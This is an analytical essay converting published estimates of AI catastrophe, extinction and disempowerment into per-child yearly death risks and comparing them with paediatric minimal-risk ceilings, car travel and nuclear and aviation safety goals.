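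Uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it, so whether doubt counts against AI depends on the starting point. Almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion, so doubt raises a tiny estimate. It lowers a high estimate, but by a much smaller factor. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind a 5 per cent estimate is worthless, and no risk in that case, the estimate falls to 2.5 per cent, whereas a much smaller doubt multiplied the superforecasters' figure by fifty.

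Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a dropped pencil won't end the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism for it, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. Researchers have, however, described mechanisms by which AI could cause a catastrophe. The catastrophes that AI could prevent might still balance those it could cause, but that is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence.

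### Who answers the surveys

The 5 per cent median among AI researchers has had critics since it appeared. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism. Other critics pointed to the survey's funding from the effective altruism movement, which has campaigned on AI risk.

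Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to the question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, but not to the question about extinction or disempowerment. He also worries, more broadly, that few respondents analyzed the risk carefully. Grace largely agrees and describes the answers as rough guesses.

If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the median would be too high. About 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. According to AI Impacts, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. The strongest check is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have joined out of concern about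 extinction.

Selection can also bias the results in the other direction. People who were undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

Even extreme non-response bias would leave a substantial mean estimate. Suppose every researcher who did not respond would have answered zero. The median for everyone invited would then be zero, but because 15 per cent responded, the mean would fall only from 16.2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. That is 24,000 per million, although it includes disempowerment that might kill nobody.

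*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at University College London. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

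Another 4.0 per cent worried about alignment and control, and 1.0 per cent about disempowerment, both of which overlap with what other surveys call existential risk. The three categories together account for at most 8.4 per cent, since one answer could fall into several. The UCL team treat the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, and it is good evidence that catastrophe isn't the first thing most AI researchers think of.

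We cannot infer how likely researchers think a catastrophe is from what they say worries them most. A researcher who is nearly certain of misinformation and puts the probability of extinction at 5 per cent could easily write "misinformation", and so could one who puts extinction at one in a billion. If you asked parents what most worries them about school, few would probably mention a fatal crash on the way there, and nobody would use their answers to set a limit on road deaths.

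The Delphi study shows how much a risk's ranking by concern can differ from its ranking by severity. Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick their three greatest concerns from 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Dangerous capabilities was among the top three concerns of 21.6 per cent of the experts, far more than the UCL figure for existential risk. The two studies asked different people, but the Delphi experts also had three choices and a printed list to remind them.

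The UCL survey also has a selection problem, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent. The figures differ because O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started the survey, but only 4.3 per cent of those invited were included in the analysis. By either figure, the UCL survey had a lower response rate than the survey it criticises.

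### Agreement among language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, word for word, that human researchers had answered (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers.

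Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements. The models learned from much the same writing, which probably included published surveys of experts, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their close agreement is therefore less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had each studied the problem separately.

A standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be as informative as the average of *n* correlated ones: *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between the errors of every pair. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. The 0.5 is illustrative and was not measured by Kauk. Newer models agree more closely than older ones, but this could be because they share more training data.

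More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive. The more capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may reflect more of what worried people have written, and Kauk can't tell which.

Human forecasters also borrow estimates from one another. Karger recalls an expert in the tournament who based forecasts on a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. When several experts give estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, some may be repeating a number they have read.

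### Averaging people who disagree

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't change the views of either side of the tournament much. A parent who trusts both sides equally gets the mean of their estimates, which depends mostly on the higher ones.

Take the sceptics and the concerned group from the 2023 collaboration, who started at 0.1 and 25 per cent:

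(0.1% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 12.55%

The sceptics' estimate has half the weight in the average but barely affects it. If they lowered it to zero, the average would fall only to 12.5 per cent, but if the concerned group halved theirs, it would fall to 6.3 per cent. Even a parent who is 99 per cent sure that the sceptics are right would estimate the risk at about 0.35 per cent, or 3,500 per million, and most of that comes from the 1 per cent probability assigned to the concerned group being right. This calculation again uses Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, with the sceptics' view as the argument that might be unsound.

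Giving little weight to people who have shown no reason to trust their estimates protects against careless or extreme answers. To ignore the concerned group, a parent would need evidence that its members are almost certainly wrong. The tournament has provided none so far, since people with high estimates of risk have forecast as well as everyone else.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root. Here it gives about 1.6 per cent, which is midway between the two estimates in powers of ten. It is a reasonable summary of what a divided group thinks, but it doesn't give the risk to a child whose parent considers the two groups equally likely to be right. It also falls to zero if one person answers zero, however many others disagree.

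## Converting both numbers to one child and one period

The strict ceiling of 0.06 per million covers one child on one car trip. The expert panel's lowest estimate of catastrophe, 0.08 per cent by 2030 if AI progress is slow, covers the whole world over several years. The estimate is about 13,000 times the ceiling, but the two can't be compared directly, because a given child might survive the catastrophe and the estimate covers a much longer period than one car trip.

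Multiplying the estimate by the share killed gives the risk to one child. Spreading that risk over the time horizon gives a yearly rate, and dividing by 365 gives a daily one:

*R* = *P* × *s*

*h* = −ln(1 − *R*) ÷ *T*

*d* = *h* ÷ 365

Here *P* is the probability of catastrophe, *s* is the average share killed, and *R* is the per-child risk over the horizon of *T* years. The annual rate is *h* and the daily rate is *d*.

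The formula uses a logarithm because a child has to survive each year to be at risk in the next. At a steady rate *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*hT*). Setting this equal to 1 − *R* and solving for *h* gives the formula. For small risks, *R* ÷ *T* is close enough, but for large ones it is too low. A 50 per cent risk over ten years works out to about 7 per cent a year. Division gives 5 per cent a year, which would produce a risk of only about 40 per cent over ten years.

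### The 0.08 per cent estimate, step by step

The panel's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 10 per cent of people to die within five years, so the share killed is at least 0.10:

*R* = 0.0008 × 0.10 = 0.00008, or 80 per million

The horizon takes some interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the deadline only as "by 2030", which could mean the start or the end of that year. The end is more likely, since another question in the same survey ran to the end of 2050 and the progress scenarios describe the end of 2030. Counting from the survey in mid-2026, that makes the horizon about 4.5 years:

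*h* = −ln(1 − 0.00008) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.000018, or 18 per million per year

*d* = 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.05 per million per day

If the forecasters had the start of 2030 in mind, the figures would be about 23 a year and 0.06 a day. But a five-year window can't fit inside four and a half years, so some forecasters may have counted a catastrophe that starts by 2030 and goes on killing people afterwards. That would lower the yearly rate somewhat.

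If an average car trip carries a risk of 0.06 per million, the risk from AI is like adding slightly less than one trip to every day of a young child's life until the end of 2030. The risk per trip calculated from recent traffic counts is lower, at 0.015 to 0.018 per million. With that figure, the risk from AI is like adding about three trips a day.

These trips are in addition to the child's real car travel, which already carries a risk of 11.3 per million a year, so the total is about 29 per million a year.

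The 80 per million is a low figure even for this estimate, because it assumes that a catastrophe kills the smallest share that meets the definition. The rest of the calculation scales with that share:

| Share killed | Per million by the end of 2030 | Per million per year | Per million per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 200 | 44 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 400 | 89 | 0.24 |
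| 100% | 800 | 178 | 0.49 |

### Why the share killed matters

Medical researchers make the same adjustment when a disease is serious but often curable. ACHRE, a US government committee on Cold War radiation experiments, gives an example from Johns Hopkins University in *Risk of Harm and Nontherapeutic Research with Children*. In 1953 investigators there injected radioactive iodine into 34 children with underactive thyroids and an unknown number of healthy ones. The committee calculated that a seven-year-old's thyroid would have received 115 rem. It put the lifetime risk at 20 thyroid cancers per million children for each rem, or 2,300 per million for that dose. Doctors can cure about 90 per cent of thyroid cancers, so the risk of death was a tenth of that, or 230 per million.

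With AI the adjustment can be far larger than tenfold. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, within five years, AI causes an event that kills a million people. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so for a given child:

0.10 × (1,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000) ≈ 0.000012, or 12 per million

The child's risk is about 2.4 per million a year. This is less than a sixth of the risk implied by the panel's estimate, even though the headline probability is 125 times the panel's 0.08 per cent.

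In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. Such figures are easy to mistake for one person's chance of dying. Physical harm was only one of the ten areas of harm that the experts considered, so reading each result as a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths would already overstate the danger to life. Reading it as a 10 per cent chance of dying would overstate a person's risk by a factor of at least 8,000.

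MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". Such a framework can be right even if each child's risk is only 2.4 per million a year, because it deals with societal risk, and a society has reasons to prevent a million deaths that don't depend on any one person's odds.

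The figure of 12 per million also assumes that the event kills exactly a million people, but the Delphi study's threshold was *more than* a million, with no upper limit. If one in a hundred such events killed everybody, that possibility alone would add 1,000 per million to the child's risk, about 80 times the original figure. Anyone converting an estimate with a low threshold has to consider the worst outcomes above it, since they can account for nearly all of the risk.

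The same reasoning applies to the panel's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity. The superforecasters of 2022 thought extinction by 2030 was a hundredth as likely as such a catastrophe. If every other catastrophe killed just 10 per cent, the average share killed would be 11 per cent, so 10 per cent is a reasonable minimum for 2030. By 2100 they thought extinction was about 18 per cent as likely as a catastrophe, which raises the minimum average to 26 per cent. Dividing one median by another is rough, but rounding can't explain so large a difference. Using a 10 per cent share therefore understates the risk more for distant deadlines than for near ones.

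The risk can also depend on where the child lives. If all the million deaths happened in the United States, which has roughly 340 million people, an American child's risk would be about 290 per million instead of 12. Spiegelhalter and Pearson warn that average risks don't represent anyone's personal risk. Age may matter too. By ACHRE's estimates, a given dose of radioactive iodine to the thyroid carries about 14 times as much lifetime cancer risk for a child under five as for a teenager of 15 to 19. An engineered disease or a famine might also kill children at a different rate from adults, but none of the forecasts gives deaths by age, so they support using only the population average.

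### What period the ceiling covers

The ceiling has a time problem of its own, because a limit on risk can apply to one procedure, a whole study, each day or all of childhood. For the 0.08 per cent estimate with 10 per cent killed, the choice decides the result:

| Reading of the ceiling | Risk from AI (per million) | Risk from car travel (per million) | AI risk ÷ car risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
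| Whole period to the end of 2030, against one average trip | 80 | 0.06 | 1,300 |
| Each day, against one average trip | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Each day, against a day of car travel | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Each year, against a year of car travel | 18 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Whole period, against the same period of car travel | 80 | 51 | 1.6 |
| All of childhood, if the yearly rate continued | 320 | 470 | 0.7 |

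The ratio is 1.6 whether both risks are measured over a day, a year or the whole period, because the length of time cancels out. The extreme ratios come from comparing risks over different lengths of time. A ratio of 1,300 compares the risk over four and a half years with the risk from a single drive.

HHS's *Recommendations regarding risk in research involving children*, which the advisory committee SACHRP approved in 2005, support comparing risks over equal periods. Under them, a procedure is minimal risk only if its harms are no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations in duration, cumulative characteristics and reversibility. Four and a half years of exposure to AI should therefore be compared with the same length of ordinary life.

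The 470 in the last row of the table combines 15 years at the young child's rate with three years at roughly 100 per million, the rate for older teenagers. Nearly two-thirds of it therefore comes from the years when friends start to drive. It is probably too high, since the teenage rate includes drivers aged 18 to 20. More importantly, HHS ties the limit to children of the same age as those in the study. Under that rule, a toddler's limit can't include the risks of being 17, so the comparison for a young child stays at 1.6.

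Applying the ceiling to each procedure separately raises a different problem, because nobody has defined a "procedure" in AI development. If a procedure were the release of a model, and companies made 1,400 releases by the end of 2030, an equal share of the 80 per million would be less than 0.06 per million for each release. Each would pass the strict ceiling, though the child would be no safer. Paediatric rules address this problem. The National Academies note that "risk can be cumulative", so procedures that are each minimal risk may exceed the limit together, and HHS wants boards to review them collectively as well as individually.

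A daily ceiling can also hide risk when the risk from a single exposure is averaged over a lifetime. Spiegelhalter and Pearson describe a method that converts a lifetime risk into a daily one by dividing by about 30,000 days. For the seven-year-old in the iodine study, this turns 230 per million into 0.008 per million a day, well below the risk of an average car trip. A board would probably not approve the injection on those grounds, because the child received it on one occasion and all the later risk followed from that.

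AI is more like the daily drive than the injection if people can stop the danger once it has begun. If companies could end the risk tomorrow by switching off their systems, each further day would be a new decision, and a daily or yearly rate would be fair. But if a company releases a model that nobody can recall, the risk from every later year belongs to that release, and the total is the right figure. Real AI development probably contains some of each, which is a reason to report both the total and the rate.

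Even where a daily rate is fair, applying the full limit anew each day is generous. The surveyed board chairs were far stricter about weekly blood draws than about a single draw. Boards would probably be less willing to approve a study that added the risk of a car trip to every day of a child's life for years than one that added it once.

### Long horizons and uneven danger

A longer horizon makes the total risk larger, but the annual rate can rise or fall. The panel gave estimates for three dates, and with slow progress and 10 per cent killed they convert as follows:

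| Deadline | Total per million | Average per million per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2030 | 80 | 18 |
| End of 2050 | 1,000 | 41 |
| End of 2100 | 2,000 | 27 |

With rapid progress, the total rises from 1,000 per million at the first deadline to 10,000 at the last, while the annual rate falls from 222 to 135. Someone could correctly quote the total for 2100 to make AI look dangerous, or the annual rate from the same forecast to make it look safe.

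Subtracting each total from the next shows when the experts expect the danger. For slow progress, the rate is 18 per million a year until the end of 2030, about 46 from 2031 to 2050, and 20 for the rest of the century. Differences between medians are only a rough guide, but the rate is clearly not constant. A parent who used the 2100 forecast's average of 27 would overstate the risk through 2030 by half and understate the risk from 2031 to 2050.

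The danger might be spread even more unevenly over a period of a few years. For example, 60 of the same 80 per million might fall in the first six months, just after a new capability arrives and before anyone has learned to defend against it, with the remaining 20 spread evenly over the next four years.

- In the first six months the child's risk is 60 per million, or 0.33 a day.
- After that it is 5 per million a year, or 0.014 a day.

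The constant-rate formula still gives 18 a year, which is wrong for every part of the period. Six months of car travel carries a risk of just under 6 per million. The risk from AI is more than ten times that at first and less than half of it later. Using only the average for the comparison would hide both differences.

Front-loading also changes how much risk remains after six months without a catastrophe. A child who reaches that point still faces 71 of the original 80 per million under a constant rate, but only 20 if the risk is front-loaded. If the danger instead grows as more systems spread, most of the risk is still to come, and a safe first six months offers little reassurance. Spiegelhalter and Pearson compare a sudden hazard to a lottery ticket that people throw away after surviving the day, and a habit such as smoking to tickets that pile up. AI models that stay in circulation could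 add risk in the second way.

When there is reason to think the danger is concentrated in a particular period, it is better to estimate the risk for that period alone and compare it with the risk of ordinary life over the same length of time. This requires a forecast of when the dangerous capability will arrive. Few surveys collect that forecast along with a risk estimate, so the usual fallback is to assume a constant rate.

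### A child born in 2026

A child born in June 2026 will turn 18 in June 2044. Under the panel's slow-progress estimates and the rates for each period, the child's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe before then is about 700 per million. The risk from that birthday to the end of 2100 is another 1,300 per million. Most of the risk in the 2100 forecast therefore comes in adulthood, when a rule about what others may do to children no longer applies. For an eight-year-old in 2026, the risk before adulthood is about 330 per million.

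Medical research gives a reason to count some of the later harm. In the radiation experiments that ACHRE reviewed, the main danger was cancer years or even decades after the exposure. The committee examined 21 studies involving about 800 children and estimated their lifetime risk of cancer. The National Academies likewise include harms that become apparent long after a study has ended. Such harm counts because the person was exposed to the risk during childhood, even if the injury appears in adulthood.

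On that principle, if a system that a company builds in 2030 kills people in 2060, those deaths count against the limit. Deaths from a system built in 2055 don't count, because a child born in 2026 will be 29 by then and have as much say as any other adult. Adults may have very little say, but that problem isn't specific to children.

Forecasters estimate when a catastrophe would happen, not when the decisions leading to it would be made, so nobody can divide the 2,000 per million exactly. The part that counts is between 700, if only deaths in childhood matter, and 2,000, if every catastrophe this century results from decisions made before 2044. The full figure is slightly too high because some people born in 2026 will die of other causes before 2100, when they would be 74. This range spans less than a factor of three, which is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty about the share of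 people killed.

A person who dies at 70 also loses far fewer years of life than a child who dies at seven. The ceilings based on child car deaths need no adjustment for this, because they count only people who died young. A strict comparison would use the 700. Much of the larger figure consists of deaths in middle and old age.

### Disempowerment and missing deadlines

When an estimate combines extinction with disempowerment, the share of people killed has to be an average over both outcomes. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this share is about half, which would convert a 5 per cent estimate to a risk of death of 25,000 per million. If the survey offers no basis for choosing a share, giving the result for several shares is better than treating the whole 5 per cent as deaths.

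The remaining harm, to people who survive under AI control, is better reported separately than converted into deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they place on the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Using 100 million instead of one million would multiply the 12 per million in the earlier example by a hundred, without any new evidence about what will happen.

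A board would count permanent disempowerment as a harm even if nobody died. HHS compares research risks with those of daily life in three respects, one of which is reversibility, and nothing in a healthy child's ordinary day resembles permanent subjection. Developers also could not use the more lenient category, a minor increase over minimal risk, because HHS limits it to procedures whose potential harms are transient and reversible.

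One way to get an annual rate from an estimate without a deadline is to borrow a time limit from a similar question. The AI researchers' median was 5 per cent both with no deadline and with a limit of 100 years, so 100 years is a defensible choice. If half of the people are killed, the risk to one child is about 250 per million a year.

The other remedy avoids choosing a horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the number of years over which the danger would have to be spread for its annual rate to fall to a given ceiling *c*:

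*T* = −ln(1 − *R*) ÷ *c*

For a per-child risk of 25,000 per million and a ceiling of 11.3 per million a year, *T* is about 2,240 years. If a catastrophe killed only 10 per cent of people, *T* would be about 440 years. It is easier to judge whether the researchers could have had so long a period in mind than to judge the exact date they were imagining.

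## Which estimates exceed which ceilings

Most of the dispute about time comes down to two readings of minimal risk. The stricter one allows AI a single total of 0.6 chances of death per million for each child, the risk that Wendler's team gave for one riskier but still ordinary car trip. The looser one allows a continuing risk equal to an average car trip every day:

0.06 × 365 = 21.9 per million a year

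A ceiling set at the risk of one car trip a day is nearly twice the 11.3 deaths per million a year that American children aged 14 and under face from all their car travel. It is this high because the 2005 estimate of risk per trip is higher than recent death counts imply. A hazard that exceeds this ceiling adds more risk than all of a child's car travel does.

### Results for each estimate

The table compares the estimates with both ceilings. Each cell gives the risk to one child in chances per million, followed in brackets by that risk as a multiple of the ceiling. A multiple above 1× exceeds the ceiling. The single total is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the share of people killed. The yearly figure is that total divided evenly over the years from the date of the forecast to its deadline.

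"Mass death" again means that more than 10 per cent of people die within five years, and the table assumes 10 per cent. It assumes that extinction or the collapse of civilisation would kill everyone. For estimates that include disempowerment, it uses Ryan Greenblatt's guess that half of people would die. The AI researchers gave no deadline, so the table assumes 100 years. Evan Hubinger's estimate appears twice because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity or all of it. The table omits the Delphi study because an event could meet its threshold without killing anyone.

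| Estimate | Share killed | Single total (ceiling 0.6) | Continuing rate (ceiling 21.9 a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters 2022, extinction by 2030 | 100% | 1 (1.7×) | 0.12 (0.006×) |
| Superforecasters 2022, mass death by 2030 | 10% | 10 (17×) | 1.2 (0.06×) |
| Sceptics 2023, extinction or collapse by 2100 | 100% | 1,200 (2,000×) | 15 (0.7×) |
| Expert panel 2026, slow progress, mass death by 2030 | 10% | 80 (130×) | 18 (0.8×) |
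| Expert panel 2026, slow progress, mass death by 2100 | 10% | 2,000 (3,300×) | 27 (1.2×) |
| Superforecasters 2022, mass death by 2100 | 10% | 2,130 (3,600×) | 27 (1.2×) |
| Expert panel 2026, slow progress, mass death by 2050 | 10% | 1,000 (1,700×) | 41 (1.9×) |
| Superforecasters 2022, extinction by 2100 | 100% | 3,800 (6,300×) | 49 (2.2×) |
| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress, mass death by 2100 | 10% | 10,000 (17,000×) | 135 (6.2×) |
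| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress, mass death by 2050 | 10% | 5,000 (8,300×) | 205 (9.3×) |
| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress, mass death by 2030 | 10% | 1,000 (1,700×) | 222 (10×) |
| AI researchers 2023, extinction or disempowerment | 50% | 25,000 (42,000×) | 253 (12×) |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100 | 100% | 30,000 (50,000×) | 390 (18×) |
| Hubinger 2026, catastrophe within ten years, at 10% | 10% | 10,000 (17,000×) | 1,005 (46×) |
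| Safety leaders 2026, extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 50% | 125,000 (210,000×) | 1,800 (82×) |
| Concerned experts 2023, extinction or collapse by 2100 | 100% | 200,000 (330,000×) | 2,900 (130×) |
| Hubinger 2026, catastrophe within ten years, at 10% | 100% | 100,000 (170,000×) | 10,500 (480×) |

Every estimate exceeds the single total. The lowest, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030, exceeds it so narrowly that the result depends on which car trip is used to set the limit. That figure is below the 2 per million that Rid and colleagues used for adolescents and adults, but 17 times the strict limit of 0.06 per million. The superforecasters' estimate is well over the single total once it includes mass death short of extinction, and the estimates in the remaining rows are at least 130 times that total.

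No plausible change to the share killed or the deadline would close gaps that large. A defender of AI would do better to reject the reading, because it compares the risk of one drive with the risk from years of exposure.

Four rows fall below the continuing rate, four exceed it by a factor of about two or less, and nine exceed it at least sixfold. The middle group is too close to the ceiling to judge clearly. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest "a very broad plausible range" and no clear line. They advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety. A board that did so would treat 0.8 and 1.2 times the ceiling as the same answer.

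The four passes are also weaker than they look. Two predate ChatGPT. The sceptics' figure leaves out disasters that humanity survives, and their 1 per cent estimate for the death of more than 60 per cent of humans implies a risk of at least 78 per million a year, 3.5 times the ceiling.

The fourth estimate that passes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, assumes slow AI progress, which now looks unlikely. Weighted across all three scenarios, the panel's estimate is 0.29 to 0.73 per cent by 2030. If a catastrophe kills 10 per cent of people, that is a risk of death of 64 to 162 per million a year, about three to seven times the ceiling.

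The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 gives a child a higher risk than their estimate for mass death, although mass death includes extinction. This is because the mass-death row is based on only 10 per cent of people dying. Combining a 0.38 per cent chance that everyone dies with a 1.75 per cent chance that a tenth of people die gives a total risk of 5,550 per million, about three times the continuing-rate ceiling.

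### The break-even probability

A reader with a different estimate can skip the table and work out the highest probability that a ceiling allows. Suppose catastrophes would arrive at a steady yearly rate λ and kill a share *f* of people. A child's yearly risk is then *f*λ. Setting it equal to the yearly ceiling *c* gives λ = *c*/*f*, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years at that rate is:

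*P** = 1 − exp(−*cT*/*f*)

An estimate below *P** passes and one above it fails. For the continuing rate with 10 per cent killed, counting from mid-2026:

- By the end of 2030, *cT*/*f* = 0.0000219 × 4.5 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 0.00099, so *P** ≈ 0.10 per cent.
- By the end of 2100, *cT*/*f* = 0.0000219 × 74.5 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 0.0163, so *P** ≈ 1.6 per cent.

(The table of results multiplies by the share killed before spreading the risk over time, while this formula does so afterwards. For probabilities this low the order hardly matters.)

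The panel's slow-progress median is therefore below the ceiling for 2030, at 0.08 per cent, and above the ceiling for 2100, at 2 per cent. The ceiling grows almost in proportion to time, so it is about 16 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. Over the same period, the panel's slow-progress estimate grows 25-fold and its rapid-progress estimate grows tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent. Relative to the ceiling, the slow-progress estimate is therefore higher for 2100 than for 2030, while the rapid-progress estimate is lower.

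When the limit is applied as a single total, the highest allowed probability of a catastrophe is 0.6 per million divided by the share of people it would kill, whatever the deadline. If a tenth of people would die, that is 6 per million.

| Yearly ceiling (per million) | Share killed | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's actual car travel (11.3) | 10% | 0.05% | 0.28% | 0.84% |
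| One average trip a day (21.9) | 10% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 1.6% |
| One average trip a day (21.9) | 50% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| One average trip a day (21.9) | 100% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Two trips a day (43.8) | 10% | 0.20% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Four trips a day (87.6) | 10% | 0.39% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Four trips a day (87.6) | 100% | 0.04% | 0.21% | 0.65% |
| *Panel's median, slow progress* | | *0.08%* | *1%* | *2%* |
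| *Panel's median, rapid progress* | | *1%* | *5%* | *10%* |

The rapid-progress estimates exceed the ceiling in every row. Even if a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, they would stay within the ceiling in 2030 only if it were set at the risk of about ten car trips a day.

Whether the slow-progress estimates exceed the ceiling depends on the inputs. With two trips a day and a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of people, they stay within it at all three dates, though only just in 2050. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, they exceed it at all three, even with four trips a day. They also exceed it at all three with 10 per cent killed if the ceiling is the risk children actually run in cars. Staying within the ceiling at 0.08 per cent therefore depends on using the older, higher figure for the risk of a trip.

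The result depends just as heavily on the share of people killed. Rearranging the formula for *f* shows that 0.08 per cent by 2030 stays within one trip a day only if a catastrophe would kill less than about 12 per cent of people on average. The definition already requires more than 10 per cent, and the superforecasters' 2022 estimates imply an average of at least 11 per cent, so the margin is at most about one percentage point.

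A board would probably struggle to justify allowing more trips. At 0.06 per million each, two trips a day carry almost four times the real risk of children's car travel, and four carry nearly eight times. The ceiling also limits the risk that other people may add, which comes on top of the risk the child already faces in travelling to school.

### A risk that everyone shares

These results all concern individual risk, the chance that a given child dies, and not societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths.

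If each of the 59.7 million American children aged 14 and under separately faced the continuing rate of 21.9 deaths per million a year, about 1,300 would die every year, more than now die in traffic accidents of all kinds. If the whole risk instead came from one event that killed all of them, the chance of it in any year would be about 1 in 46,000, and in nearly every year no child would die from this risk.

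Medical researchers rarely have to distinguish these two cases, because one child's bad reaction to a drug doesn't cause another's, and a board can halt a trial after the first death. Scattered deaths from AI would give the same kind of warning, but a shared catastrophe might give none. It would also take away the parents, hospitals and governments that look after the survivors of ordinary accidents.

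People who regulate dangerous technologies often limit both the risk to an individual and the expected number of deaths. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes several proposals from around the time of the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. In one, the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, suggested a maximum risk of death of 10 per million a year for the person most at risk, and a maximum of 0.1 expected deaths a year for every 1,000 megawatts of capacity. The individual limit is close to a child's risk from car travel.

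The two limits are equal when 10,000 people bear the maximum individual risk, since 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1. If more people are equally exposed, the population limit is stricter, and each person's permitted risk has to fall. An individual limit of 10 per million was tolerable for a reactor because few people live right next to one. AI exposes everyone, and the same individual risk spread over 8.2 billion people means 82,000 expected deaths a year.

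The policy the NRC adopted for a trial period in 1983 was much stricter, even for individuals. Under it, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby people's existing risk of prompt death from other accidents. For a child, 0.1 per cent of the yearly risk from traffic is about 0.017 per million. Including falls, drownings and other accidents would raise that limit, but the panel's slow-progress estimate of 18 per million a year is about a thousand times higher than the limit based on traffic alone.

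Both standards compare a new hazard with everyday danger. On the reading used here, the minimal-risk standard allows a new risk as large as one part of that danger, while the nuclear goal allows only a thousandth of the total.

For society as a whole, the NRC wanted the risks of nuclear power to be comparable to or less than those of "viable competing technologies". Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had earlier cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for nuclear power, with a goal of fewer than two. For AI, the obvious competitor is slower AI development. By the panel's medians for 2030, rapid progress carries more than 12 times the risk of slower development.

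The committee also wanted one accident that killed many people to count for more than many accidents that killed the same number in total, and proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this makes 100 deaths in one accident count as 100^1.2, or about 250. In an event that killed 820 million people, each death would count about 60 times as much as a death in an accident that killed one person. The slow-progress estimate for 2030 would then rise from 0.8 times the continuing-rate ceiling to about 50 times, so even a mild preference for avoiding large disasters is enough to move it above the ceiling. The committee was thinking of reactor accidents, however, and this stretches its rule a long way.

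The panel's slow-progress estimate for 2030 also exceeds a limit based on frequency. In 1976 the committee suggested that a reactor accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen less than once per million reactor-years. A hundred reactors at that limit would have a combined risk of 100 per million a year. The panel's estimate implies a yearly chance of about 178 per million for an event that would kill hundreds of millions of people.

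*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar standard in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one plane. With 10,000 planes always in the air, that would still allow a catastrophic accident about every 11 years. An industry can tolerate such a rate because investigators can find the fault and engineers can fix it, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

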